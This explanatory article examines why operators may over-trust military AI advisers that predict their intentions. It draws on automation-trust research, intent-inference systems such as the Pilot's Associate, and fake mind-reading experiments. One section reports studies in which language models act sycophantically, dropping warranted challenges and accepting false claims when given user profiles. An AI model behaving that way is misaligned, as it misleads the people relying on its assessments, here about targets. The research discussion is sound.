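# Why human operators may over-trust AI tactical advisers that seem to anticipate their intentions

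## What it means to over-trust a tactical adviser

A tactical adviser is software that recommends identifications, targets or courses of action to a person who formally makes the decision. Military writers usually call it an AI decision-support system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists examples from recent wars. Israel has used Gospel and Lavender to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza, Ukraine uses Delta and Kropyva to combine battlefield sensor data, and the United States reportedly used the Maven Smart System heavily in its war with Iran.

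An operator over-trusts a tactical adviser when they trust it more than its performance on the task at hand warrants. Overtrust can begin with intent inference, estimating a person's current goal or next action from what they have done, asked or said. Software that does this can offer help before anyone asks for it. The operator may see the prediction as a kind of mind-reading, conclude that a system that understands them so well must also understand the battle, and check its advice less carefully.

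### An intercept plan that arrives early

In a hypothetical case, an air-defence officer is watching an unidentified aircraft fly towards a naval base. Its crew has not answered two radio calls, and its transponder, the device that broadcasts an aircraft's identity, is silent. The officer checks the fuel of two fighters patrolling nearby and measures their distance from the aircraft. She is about to ask the adviser for an intercept plan when the exact plan she had in mind appears on her screen. It marks the aircraft as hostile, assigns both fighters and gives a meeting point four minutes away.

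The adviser has correctly predicted what the operator intends, but this should not impress her much, because the evidence was on her own console. A person who looks up fuel states and measures the distance to an unknown aircraft probably wants to intercept it. Her clicks provide no evidence about whether the aircraft is hostile. That depends on the radar track, the day's flight plans and whether an airliner with an electrical fault has strayed off its route. Even if the aircraft is hostile, intercepting it may be unwise, for instance if the enemy sent it to draw both fighters away from the base.

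An adviser's success in predicting the officer is at most weak evidence that it can identify the aircraft correctly or choose well what to do about it. An adviser that predicted her perfectly would propose the plan she wanted even when she was mistaken. Engineers who built the prediction component well may have built the others well too, but that possibility is no substitute for a record of how often the adviser's identifications are right.

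### Trust, reliance and calibration

The standard definitions come from research on automation in cockpits, factories and ships. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In the air-defence case, trust is the officer's confidence that the plan on her screen will help her protect the base.

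Reliance is the officer's behaviour, such as approving the plan or leaving the identification to the software. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. The officer believes that the adviser has a good record, so she feels confident in it, which leads her to intend to follow its plan and then to approve it. Other factors can intervene at each step. She may trust the adviser but be too busy to open the plan, or follow it despite her distrust because she has only four minutes and must also watch six other aircraft.

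Researchers have observed both mismatches. In *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) reviewed studies in which operators reported high trust in a system but chose to do the task manually, and others in which operators reported low trust but relied on a poor system, especially under heavy workload. They concluded that a given level of trust does not predict a given behaviour. An experiment in which people report trusting a system more therefore does not by itself show that they check it less.

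Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See plot a person's trust against the system's capability. The two match along the diagonal, while points above it represent overtrust and points below it represent distrust. A person can therefore trust a system a great deal without over-trusting it. If the adviser's fuel calculations are always correct, an officer who accepts them without question is well calibrated. If its identifications are right six times in ten and she treats them as right eight times in ten, she over-trusts it, even though she has some doubts.

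Two further ideas from Lee and See, resolution and specificity, refine the definition. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. An officer with poor resolution trusts the adviser about equally whether its identifications are right 60 or 95 percent of the time. Specificity is how closely her trust is tied to a particular function or moment. With high functional specificity, she has separate levels of trust for the adviser's predictions of her requests, its identifications and its plans. If her functional specificity is low, she has one level of trust for the whole system, so a run of well-timed plans can raise her trust in its identification of an aircraft as hostile. With high temporal specificity, her trust falls when conditions worsen, such as when the enemy starts jamming the radar.

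An operator could easily mistake a good result on one function for evidence about another. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, described a trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system produced courses of action in less than a minute, and 97 percent were rated viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were rated viable. The comparison somewhat favoured the software, because its vendor had cleaned and translated the data beforehand and the trial lasted only two weeks. Even taken at face value, the 97 percent measures only whether plans could work given constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces. An officer who took it as a measure of how well the system identifies aircraft would be over-trusting the system.

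### Misuse and disuse

Operators who trust an adviser too much or too little often use it poorly. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underutilization "disuse." The officer misuses the adviser if she approves the intercept based on the "hostile" label alone. Switching off a useful identification alarm because it has annoyed her all week would be disuse.

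Over-trust and under-trust have both occurred outside the laboratory. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. They also cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which are hard to avoid when real threats are rare. Suppose that one aircraft in a thousand is hostile, and that the adviser's alarm sounds for 99 percent of hostile aircraft and 2 percent of harmless ones. Among 100,000 aircraft, the 100 hostile ones set off 99 alarms and the 99,900 harmless ones set off 1,998, so fewer than one alarm in twenty is genuine. An officer who learns this may stop responding, and she will then miss the rare alarm that matters. The designers created this problem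 by setting the alarm's threshold without regard to how rare attackers are. Parasuraman and Riley call the wider failing automation abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for what it does to human performance.

### Complacency, automation bias and two kinds of error

Misuse can begin with attention or with judgement. Automation complacency is a problem of attention, in which the operator checks an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes require. During a busy watch, for example, the officer stops comparing the adviser's labels with the flight plans. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Checking less is not complacent in itself. Nobody can check everything,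 and an officer who rarely checks a function is using her time sensibly if it rarely fails and a failure would do little harm.

Automation bias concerns judgement. The operator uses an automated recommendation instead of searching for evidence themselves, as when the officer reads "hostile" and never opens the list of flight plans. Kahn and colleagues borrow an older description of this as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing". They add that in more severe cases, people favour the recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. The officer would then open the list, find an airliner due on that route, and send the fighters anyway.

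The two conditions overlap. Drnec and colleagues treat both as causes of misuse, and in both the operator monitors too little. In practice it may be hard to say which of them led an officer to skip the flight plans. Their results are easier to tell apart:

- An error of commission is acting on a wrong recommendation. The officer sends armed fighters against an airliner because the plan marks it as hostile.
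- An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no alert. A real attacker crosses the officer's radar screen the next night, the adviser displays nothing, and she leaves it alone.

Some researchers divide reliance along the same line. Drnec and colleagues use "compliance" for following an alarm or recommendation, and "reliance" for taking the absence of an alarm to mean that all is well. False alarms reduce compliance, while missed alarms reduce reliance in this narrow sense. (In the broader sense, reliance covers both.) The distinction matters especially for software that anticipates requests. An early plan encourages compliance, but an officer who has grown used to early plans might also take their absence as a sign that nothing needs doing, which would make her prone to errors of omission as well. This is a conjecture, although it follows from the way people treat silent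 alarms.

### The opposite error

People also reject algorithmic advice that is better than their own judgement. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave this behaviour its name. In the paper's first study, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. Some watched a statistical model forecast the success of 15 past students and saw each student's actual result after the forecast. Others made their own forecasts, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether a bonus of up to $10 would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

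The model outperformed the human forecasters in all five studies that Dietvorst and colleagues ran. Yet people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform a human. The researchers attribute this to the model's visible mistakes, because people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. The participants were mostly students and online workers who faced no enemy or time pressure, so the studies provide little evidence of how common this aversion to algorithms is among officers. They do show that the aversion exists and that a good track record does not always overcome it.

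In the air-defence case, the officer would show aversion if the adviser correctly marked the aircraft as an airliner, but she remembered a blunder it made last week, overruled it and sent the fighters. The definition requires the advice to be better than her own judgement, so she would be right to ignore an adviser that is worse than she is.

Kahn and colleagues argue that a person can be free of automation bias without being averse to automation, because they may simply use the system well. They also argue that high bias rules out high aversion, but this needs qualifying once we consider each of the system's functions separately. The same officer could accept all the adviser's identifications without question and reject its sound fuel calculations.

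### What fielded advisers do in late 2026

The most widely used American system of the kind in the case is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. In a memo of 9 March 2026 obtained by DefenseScoop (2026), Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a program of record, which gives it stable funding. Every American combatant command already uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The U.S. Army described plans for a standard eight-hour operator course in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*.

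*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how a targeting session runs. Computer-vision models search live satellite or drone video and automatically put a yellow box around each potential target. The system shows nearby aircraft or weapons only after the user selects a target. The user then compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel before ordering the strike.

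GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for general-purpose language models, generally responds only when prompted. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok came later, as Lopez reported in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, CDAO (2026), counted more than 1.6 million users in the first six months. Users type prompts or build assistants for jobs such as writing after-action reports, an example from the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*. (The Trump administration has renamed the Department of Defense the Department of War.) Much of this is office work, and the platform gives tactical advice only when somebody asks a tactical question.

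Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced on 25 June 2026, is a closer example. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes software agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The agents do not select or strike targets on their own. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, lists "predictive targeting" among the intended uses. Because the agents scan continuously, they start work before a commander asks a question, which is a kind of anticipation.

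In these accounts, though, the software anticipates events on the battlefield. Defense One (2025) reported a similar plan at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. The agency wanted to extend Maven to warn of threats, using models for the equipment or behaviours it considers most important. The department's announcement of Agent Network does not mention inferring what a commander is about to ask for, which the adviser in the air-defence case does.

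An operator may not notice whether the software modelled the commander or only the enemy, because a list of options that arrives when the commander wants it looks the same in both cases.

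## How an adviser predicts what its operator will do

Software that models its user is much older than current military AI. In the mid-1980s, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the US Air Force began the Pilot's Associate, a set of cooperating programs for the pilot of a single-seat fighter. Some assessed the aircraft and the enemy, others made plans, and an interface chose what to put on the cockpit screens. Miller and Dorneich (2006) explain in *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* that pilots had more data than they could absorb, so the designers wanted the software to work out what a pilot was trying to do and display the information he needed to do it. Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas each received about $40 million, and by 1991 both had demonstrated a full mission in simulation.

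### From an action to a goal

Rouse and Hammer, in *Assessing the Impact of Modeling Limits on Intelligent Systems*, a report for NASA, describe how the interface interpreted a pilot's actions. Its knowledge formed a graph, with actions at the bottom and plans and goals above them, and rules connected each level to the next. Raising the landing gear, for example, could belong to any of four plans:

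- climbing after take-off
- abandoning a landing and going around for another try
- retracting gear that had failed to lock, in order to lower it again
- landing on the aircraft's belly with the gear up

The software checked the conditions attached to each rule. For example, a belly landing was a sensible explanation of the pilot's actions only if at most one of the three landing gear still worked after several attempts. When a plan fitted, the software searched upwards from it until it reached a plan or goal that was already active. Each active plan listed the information it required, and the interface displayed that information. A pilot whose actions matched a normal landing could therefore get a map of the airport and its radio frequencies without asking.

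Rouse and Hammer separate planning, which prescribes what the pilot should do, from plan interpretation, which describes what the pilot is doing. In their example of a landing with limited thrust, a planner needs to check whether the engine is damaged, but an interpreter should check how much thrust the pilot is using, because he may be practising the manoeuvre with a healthy engine. An interpreter that works properly therefore recognises a plan whether or not it is good.

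### The associate in the Apache

The US Army extended the idea to two-seat attack helicopters with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a programme of about $80 million that ended in 1999 with a year of flight tests in a modified Apache. Miller and Hannen (1999), who worked on the system at Honeywell and Boeing, describe it in *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*. Before take-off, the system received a network of the mission's tasks, with conditions that started and ended each one. During the flight, it marked tasks as active, expected or complete as the crew's actions and the sensor reports met those conditions.

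A component called the crew intent estimator looked for departures from the plan by comparing the crew's behaviour with templates, patterns of actions typical of particular tasks. For example, soldiers with rifles might fire on a helicopter that is flying to a reconnaissance area. The sensors cannot detect small-arms fire, but the crew start evasive manoeuvres, swing a weapon round and talk on the radio. This matches "actions on contact," the task of responding to an unexpected enemy, so the estimator adds that task to the network. The interface then removes navigation symbols from the map, adds threat symbols and zooms in. If the crew go on to attack, a weapons page may replace the copilot's flight page. Four small buttons on each pilot's panel displayed the inferred tasks and let the crew correct them.

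Eight pilots, in four crews, tried the associate in Boeing's simulator in early 1998. Each crew flew 14 short scenarios and four full missions of an hour or more, half with the associate and half with the same advanced sensors and automation but no associate. The intent estimator ran for only one task, actions on contact. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), the pilots gave an average of 4.15 for how often the software recognised this task when it should have. They gave 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then," for how often it recognised the task when they meant to fly on past the threat. Their average workload score was 46 with the associate and 57 without it. None of the pilots switched off any of the display functions, although they could have.

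Miller and Hannen concluded that software need not track a pilot's intent perfectly for pilots to accept it. They based this on eight people's opinions, gathered by questionnaire, and had not yet analysed the objective performance data. The questionnaire also cannot show how often the pilots missed a wrong inference by the software, since they could not report errors they hadn't noticed.

Miller and Dorneich recall that most associate programmes had to deal with conservative, mistrustful pilots, who were often unwilling to use the systems in realistic settings unless they could control or override them. Miller and Dorneich advise developers not to rely too heavily on inferred intent, partly because operators resent losing control.

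### Scoring the goals

Probabilities let software express how strongly an action favours one goal over another. Cooper, Horvitz and Curry (1988), in *Conceptual Design of Goal Understanding Systems*, built an early prototype for NASA that tracked the likelihood of three competing pilot goals. It started from the phase of flight and revised the likelihoods as it received evidence such as the pilot's activity, radar findings and conversations with air traffic control. (Horvitz later worked on the Microsoft research project behind Clippy, the Office paperclip. Miller and Dorneich called the Office assistants the largest and most fully deployed associate system of their time.)

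The standard way to revise such an estimate is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(action)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the software observes the action. P(action | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with that goal would take the action. P(action) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all goals, and dividing by it makes the revised probabilities add up to one.

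In the air-defence case, suppose the adviser considers two goals. The officer may want to intercept the aircraft or to identify it further, for example by calling it on another radio frequency. On earlier watches, officers in her position chose to intercept 30 percent of the time, so the priors are 0.3 for intercepting and 0.7 for identifying.

She first checks the fuel of the two fighters. Officers do this with probability 0.8 if they intend to intercept the aircraft and 0.2 if they want to identify it. Multiplying gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for intercepting and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for identifying. These sum to 0.38, so the probability that she wants to intercept rises from 0.3 to 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.63.

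She then measures the distance from the fighters to the aircraft, an action with a likelihood of 0.6 if her goal is to intercept and 0.1 if it is to identify. With the earlier results as the new priors, this gives 0.63 × 0.6 = 0.378 and 0.37 × 0.1 = 0.037, and the probability that she intends to intercept rises to 0.91. If the designers set the software to offer help once a goal's probability passes 0.9, it sends the goal to a separate planning program. That program works out which fighters can reach the aircraft and where, and the plan appears before the officer asks for it.

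The 0.91 applies only to the officer's goal, because every number in the calculation describes what officers do. If a designer printed "91%" beside the plan, the officer could easily misread it as confidence in the "hostile" label.

The figure of 0.91 may be too high even as an estimate of her goal. The second step assumes that, among officers with the same goal, those who check the fuel are no more or less likely to measure the distance than those who don't. If officers habitually do both together whatever their goal, measuring the distance adds little evidence and the probability should stay near 0.63.

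### Language models and user profiles

An adviser built on a language model makes similar predictions without a list of goals. The model generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to follow its input, which can include the officer's latest prompt, the earlier conversation and a stored profile of her. If she asks about the fighters' fuel and then about their distance from the unknown aircraft, an offer to plan an intercept is a likely continuation. The goal is only implicit in this process, so designers cannot look up a figure like 0.91 to see how strongly the model favours one goal.

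Profiles carry information from earlier conversations into the current one. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) built profiles of 38 students at American colleges, who had sent a chatbot an average of 90 queries each over two weeks. A model read each student's conversation in chunks of 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and extracted details about the student. The researchers then put the resulting profile into the prompt for later questions. A similar profile of the air-defence officer might record that she tends to intercept early and prefers to send two fighters.

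Models can infer a good deal about people from ordinary conversations. Jain and colleagues had two models guess each student's political views from the full conversation, then asked the students to rate the guesses. By those ratings, GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses were somewhat accurate for 71 percent of the students and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45 percent, although many of the conversations were about coursework and student life.

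### How sycophancy arises

An officer's request may reveal what she believes as well as what she wants. If she types "plan an intercept of the hostile," the model receives both her goal and her belief that the aircraft is hostile. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user seems to believe or want. A sycophantic adviser might leave out a doubt about the aircraft's identity that it would have raised if she had asked neutrally. In the Apache's associate, separate modules estimated the crew's intent and assessed the targets. When a single language model does both jobs, its estimate of what the officer wants and believes can distort its assessment of the aircraft.

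A common explanation is the way developers train these models. People compare two answers to the same question, and training rewards the model for producing the kind of answer they prefer. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this explanation at Meta on three collections of human comparisons. They calculated how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters in Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Annotators for another collection,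 Community Alignment, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Training on human preferences could therefore make models flatter users in some cases, but these data give little support to the idea that people generally reward flattery. The researchers did not train models on the comparisons, so they did not measure how much sycophancy each collection would produce.

Developers also use language models to score answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views, and those for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong.

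The team then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with criteria that favoured each of 20 values and, separately, with criteria that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of cases on average, compared with 36.9 percent for those trained to favour the opposites. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values, but it was modest, and the team had chosen values likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the direction of the difference varied.

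### What personal context does to agreement

A simple test for sycophancy is to ask a model a factual question, reply "Are you sure?" and see whether it abandons a correct answer. Other tests count how often a model agrees with a user's claim, but agreement alone is a poor measure because users are often right.

To get round this, Jain and colleagues used ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not even suggest that the writer had done anything wrong. They then compared answers given with no personal context to answers given with a student's profile in the prompt. The profile raised sycophancy substantially in three of the five models:

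| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Estimated change with a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | no significant change |

Llama 4 Scout became 25 points more sycophantic when it received the student's actual conversations. It also became 15 points more sycophantic when it received artificial conversations that contained nothing about the student, so some of the 25-point increase may come simply from the length of the text.

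Jain and colleagues also tested whether a model slants its explanations of political topics towards the user's views. The students rated on a four-point scale how closely the explanations matched their own politics. Access to the conversation raised these ratings by roughly a quarter to half a point, but only when the model could infer the student's views accurately.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 test messages, which they call SycoDrift, and labelled the claim in each one beforehand as, for example, invalid or contested. A grading model, which agreed with human judgements about 92 percent of the time, then checked whether each answer challenged a claim that needed challenging. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. Agreement rose in every model, from 0.3 points for Claude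 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, which suggests that the increase came from the match between profile and user. The increase shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

Two of their other results bear on military use. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by almost the same amount whether the stakes were medium or high. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34 percent of messages that signalled little openness to disagreement, compared with 14 percent of messages that signalled a lot. Officers under time pressure may write short, firm messages that seem closed to disagreement. It is unknown whether a tactical adviser would respond in the same way, because both teams tested general-purpose models on civilian questions, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues used invented users.

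Stored profiles can also lead an adviser to accept a false claim about past events. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for assistants with long-term memory, includes cases where a user refers to something that is not in the stored record, to test whether the assistant accepts the reference. The officer might write that this aircraft is flying the same route as the attacker she dealt with on Tuesday. If there was no such attacker, an adviser that accepts her claim adds a false precedent to her case for intercepting.

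### Where the inference fails

Some actions fit several goals about equally well. Raising the landing gear, for example, fits four plans, and the software can choose between them only if its rules include conditions that distinguish them. The Apache's associate had similar trouble when pilots detected a threat but intended to fly past it. In Bayesian terms, an action that is equally likely under two goals does not change their relative probabilities.

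The officer may also change her mind. At 0.91, the odds that she wants to intercept the aircraft are about ten to one. Suppose she then opens the list of flight plans, which is six times as likely if she wants to identify the aircraft as if she wants to intercept it. The estimate falls only to 0.63, so the adviser still treats interception as the likelier goal. To bring the estimate back to 0.3, she would have to take another action that is four times as likely if she wants to identify the aircraft, such as calling it again. Designers can make the software respond faster by giving old actions less weight, but a stray click will then move the estimate further.

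An adviser can also misread an operator who holds a false belief. Many systems assume that people act sensibly given the facts. Levine's *Concurrent Plan Recognition & Execution for Human-Robot Teams* describes a program for robots that assumes their human partners are rational and cooperative. It discards any choice that would make the shared plan fail, for instance by missing a deadline. Suppose the officer selects two fighters for an intercept. They are low on fuel, but she believes a tanker is still nearby to refuel them, when it left ten minutes ago. Software that worked on Levine's principle would rule out an intercept, since the fighters could not complete one, and attribute some other goal to her. To interpret her actions correctly, it would need to represent her beliefs separately from the facts. It could then warn her that the tanker has gone.

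Software can also identify a crew's goal correctly and still reinforce the false belief that led to it. The Apache's associate used the crew's behaviour as evidence of threats that its sensors had missed. This is reasonable when the crew can see something the sensors cannot. But if the crew mistook a flash of sunlight for gunfire and took evasive action, the associate could infer a threat and rearrange their displays accordingly. The crew might then take the new displays as confirmation from the sensors, although their own manoeuvres had triggered them.

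An operator may face a situation that the designers did not include or that is missing from the software's training data. *Concept of a Goal and Plan Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance* (2023) notes that assistants often depend on a predefined plan and can stop being useful when events make that plan obsolete. The article proposes inferring the pilot's intent by working out which goals would make the observed actions part of a sensible plan. This reduces the need to store a template for every course of action, but the software still needs an accurate model of what pilots can do and why. Testing may not expose gaps in that model because, as Rouse and Hammer point out, test designers are unlikely to include conditions they do not know about.

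The software can be overconfident if its list of possible goals is missing one. Suppose the officer was checking whether the two fighters needed replacing before their fuel ran low. This third goal has a prior of 0.1, so the priors of the other two fall proportionally, to 0.27 and 0.63. Under the new goal, the fuel check has a likelihood of 0.9 and the distance measurement 0.5. Given the same two actions, the probability of an intercept is now only 0.69, well below the threshold for offering a plan. An adviser with only the original two goals would still calculate 0.91, because it has to divide all the probability between them.

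## Why a correct prediction can look like mind-reading

When the intercept plan appears, the officer cannot see the calculation behind it. She knows only that she was about to ask for a plan and had told nobody. She may conclude that the software has some access to her thoughts, a belief called a mind-reading attribution, although it has only predicted her behaviour. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the belief that an AI can infer one's thoughts as one of two main reasons people ascribe minds to AI.

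Some of the most direct evidence on such beliefs comes from psychologists who built fake mind-reading machines and used stage magic to make them appear to work.

### The hair-dryer scanner

In *Empirical neuroenchantment*, Ali, Lifshitz and Raz (2014) told 58 undergraduates that a new kind of brain scanner could decode their thoughts. The McGill University researchers had built the scanner from 1960s medical scrap and the dome of an old hair dryer. They named the technology "Spintronics," put up warning signs like those around a real MRI scanner, and taped meaningless electrodes to each student's face.

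Each student chose a two-digit number, a three-digit number, a colour and a country, wrote them down and hid the paper in a pocket. The student then sat under the dome and thought about each item in turn while a video showed rotating slices of a brain. The experimenter had secretly learned the four items using a magician's technique, and the computer displayed them at the end of the "scan".

The students then rated how strongly they believed in the scanner, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (extremely), and 76 percent gave it 4 or more. Twenty-six of them were taking an advanced course on brain imaging with Raz, who had told them repeatedly that mind-reading of this kind is impossible and tested them on it in the final exam. He had also told them about his past as a magician and performed mind-reading tricks in class. About 65 percent of these students still believed in the scanner, compared with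 about 84 percent of the other 32, by subtraction, so the course made some difference but left most of its students convinced.

The experiment also tested whether a successful demonstration made people believe in abilities they had not seen. Before and after the computer displayed the four items, the students rated whether the scanner could work out even more complex thoughts. Belief rose in both groups, but relative to how much individual students varied, the rise was about three times as large among those who had not taken the course. An officer would make a similar inference if she decided, after one well-timed plan, that the adviser also understood why she wanted it.

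### What a match is evidence for

The students were right to rule out luck. There are 90 two-digit numbers and 900 three-digit numbers, so a machine that guessed at random would get both right once in 81,000 attempts, and it would still have to guess the colour and the country. A working scanner and a competent magic trick would both produce a match every time, so the match is not evidence for one over the other. By Bayes' rule, a student's conclusion should depend on how likely each explanation seemed beforehand.

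Suppose a student who knows little about brain imaging thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the scanner works, a 1 percent chance that the experimenters are using a trick, and a 94 percent chance that the machine fails. The match makes failure very unlikely, so the odds become five to one that the scanner works, or 83 percent. A student from Raz's course might start with 0.5 percent for a working scanner and 5 percent for a trick. After the same match, that student should give the scanner only about a 9 percent chance.

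Believing in the scanner can be reasonable. In Splinter's *Scientists tricked people into thinking a machine implanted thoughts in their brain*, Jay Olson, who led later experiments with fake scanners at McGill, said that once his participants saw the machine guess correctly, they "drew the most reasonable conclusion possible from what we told them." Ali and colleagues concede that their students may have been right to defer to specialists in a university laboratory. Their experiment also cannot separate the appeal of brain imaging from the more general effect of meeting experts. The students from Raz's course are harder to excuse, because they knew that the machine was implausible and that its inventor did magic. Many of them may never have considered that it was a trick.

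Another explanation for the early plan is that the adviser worked from the air-defence officer's clicks, which could lead to it almost as reliably as access to her thoughts would. She can easily explain the plan this way if she knows that the software records what she looks up. But if nobody has told her what information it uses, she may not think of her clicks, and mind-reading or a deep understanding of air defence will seem more likely than it should.

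### The same trick with a different story

What people have heard about a machine can also affect how they experience a match. In an experiment published in 2016, Olson's team told 60 people that a brain scanner could read and influence their thoughts. The Psychologist's *Using a cocktail of magic and fMRI, psychologists implanted thoughts* (2016) describes how the participants went through the briefing, safety screening and calibration of a real brain scan, then lay down in a mock scanner.

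In the mind-reading task, each participant silently thought of a two-digit number. The researcher appeared to copy the scanner's answer onto a clipboard, asked the participant to name the number, and then turned the clipboard round to show the same number. The team did not fully explain the trick, but The Psychologist suggests that the researcher wrote the number only after hearing it, using a shard of pencil lead hidden on a fake thumb tip.

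The mind-influencing task used the same trick, but the researchers said the machine would put a number into the participant's head. People reported less control over their choice in this task and took longer to make it, although they chose freely in both tasks. The team found the same pattern in a second experiment and interviewed the participants afterwards. One said a number had "popped in", and another described a voice dragging them away from the number they had in mind. The researchers excluded a few people who doubted that the machine was influencing them, so the results apply only to those who believed it was.

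In both tasks, participants saw a number that matched their own and had only the researchers' story as a guide to whether the machine had detected their choice or caused it. An intercept plan that appears before the officer asks for one is ambiguous in the same way. The adviser may have predicted her request, or she may have been undecided until the plan gave her the idea. If she approves it, the software could log a correct prediction in either case. A vendor who advertises that the adviser understands commanders' intent encourages her to assume that it predicted her decision, even though it may have influenced it.

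### From correct guesses to false feedback

A person who has seen a machine get checkable things right may then believe it about things they cannot check. In *Emulating Future Neurotechnology Using Magic*, Olson and Cyr (2022) led 59 participants to believe that a machine could infer their preferences, detect their errors and reveal their deep-seated attitudes. The equipment combined a sham MRI scanner with a sham EEG system, a device for recording the brain's electrical activity, and the researchers said that it used AI to decode the recordings. They deliberately built trust by having the machine appear to decode people's preferences and attitudes. Many participants were amazed, and none voiced any suspicion.

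The machine then gave each participant feedback about their brain's supposed attitude towards charity. The researchers had decided at random whether this would be positive or negative. About 80 percent of the people in each group offered explanations for the feedback, and their stated attitudes shifted in its direction. The feedback did not affect their behavior when they had the chance to donate.

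This sequence resembles the way a well-timed plan could lead to overtrust, but the evidence is incomplete. All the participants saw the machine's earlier successes, so the experiment cannot show how much these added to the effect of the equipment and the setting. The feedback was also about the participants' own attitudes. Most people accept that they do not fully understand their attitudes, so they can believe that a machine might correct them. An officer has less reason to think that software that predicts her intentions can also identify an aircraft.

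People may also be wrong about whether a prediction matched their intention. In *Exploring the Mechanism of Choice Blindness*, Olson, Artenie and colleagues describe how people can fail to notice that somebody has replaced the option they chose with another. Researchers have demonstrated this with consumer, financial, political and moral choices, and the switch can change people's attitudes.

If the officer had vaguely pictured sending one fighter and the plan assigned two, she might still accept the plan as exactly what she had in mind. If she then reported that the adviser had predicted her perfectly, she would be partly mistaken about what she had intended. The Apache pilots who rated how often the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate recognised their task may have made similar mistakes, because they gave their ratings after seeing what it inferred. A fairer test would have operators record their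 intentions before the software displays anything.

### Predictions that fit almost anyone

Some predictions seem accurate because they are too vague to be wrong. The Barnum effect, also known as the Forer effect, is people's tendency to accept general descriptions as uniquely true of themselves. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) traces it to a 1949 study in which Forer told people that a generic personality description had been written for them. 18Forty's *AI Knows You Better Than You Think. That’s a Problem* describes a classroom experiment of this kind in which students rated their descriptions 4.26 on average, on a scale from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). Forty-one percent gave a perfect score, and nobody gave less than 2.

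The intercept plan specifies two fighters and a meeting point four minutes away, and any of these details could differ from what the officer wanted. But an adviser built on a language model can add vaguer statements to such a plan. It might write that she prefers to act early while keeping her options open, which describes most air-defence officers. If she thinks this shows unusual insight into her, her reaction is an example of the Barnum effect.

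*Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) tested how readily people believe invented predictions that seem to come from an AI. The researchers recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of the 238 who finished and passed the attention checks. Participants gave the time and place of their birth, took a short personality test and played an investment game in which they divided $10,000 of virtual money among investments of different risk over ten rounds. The researchers had promised them personal predictions based on astrology, their personality and an AI's analysis of their play.

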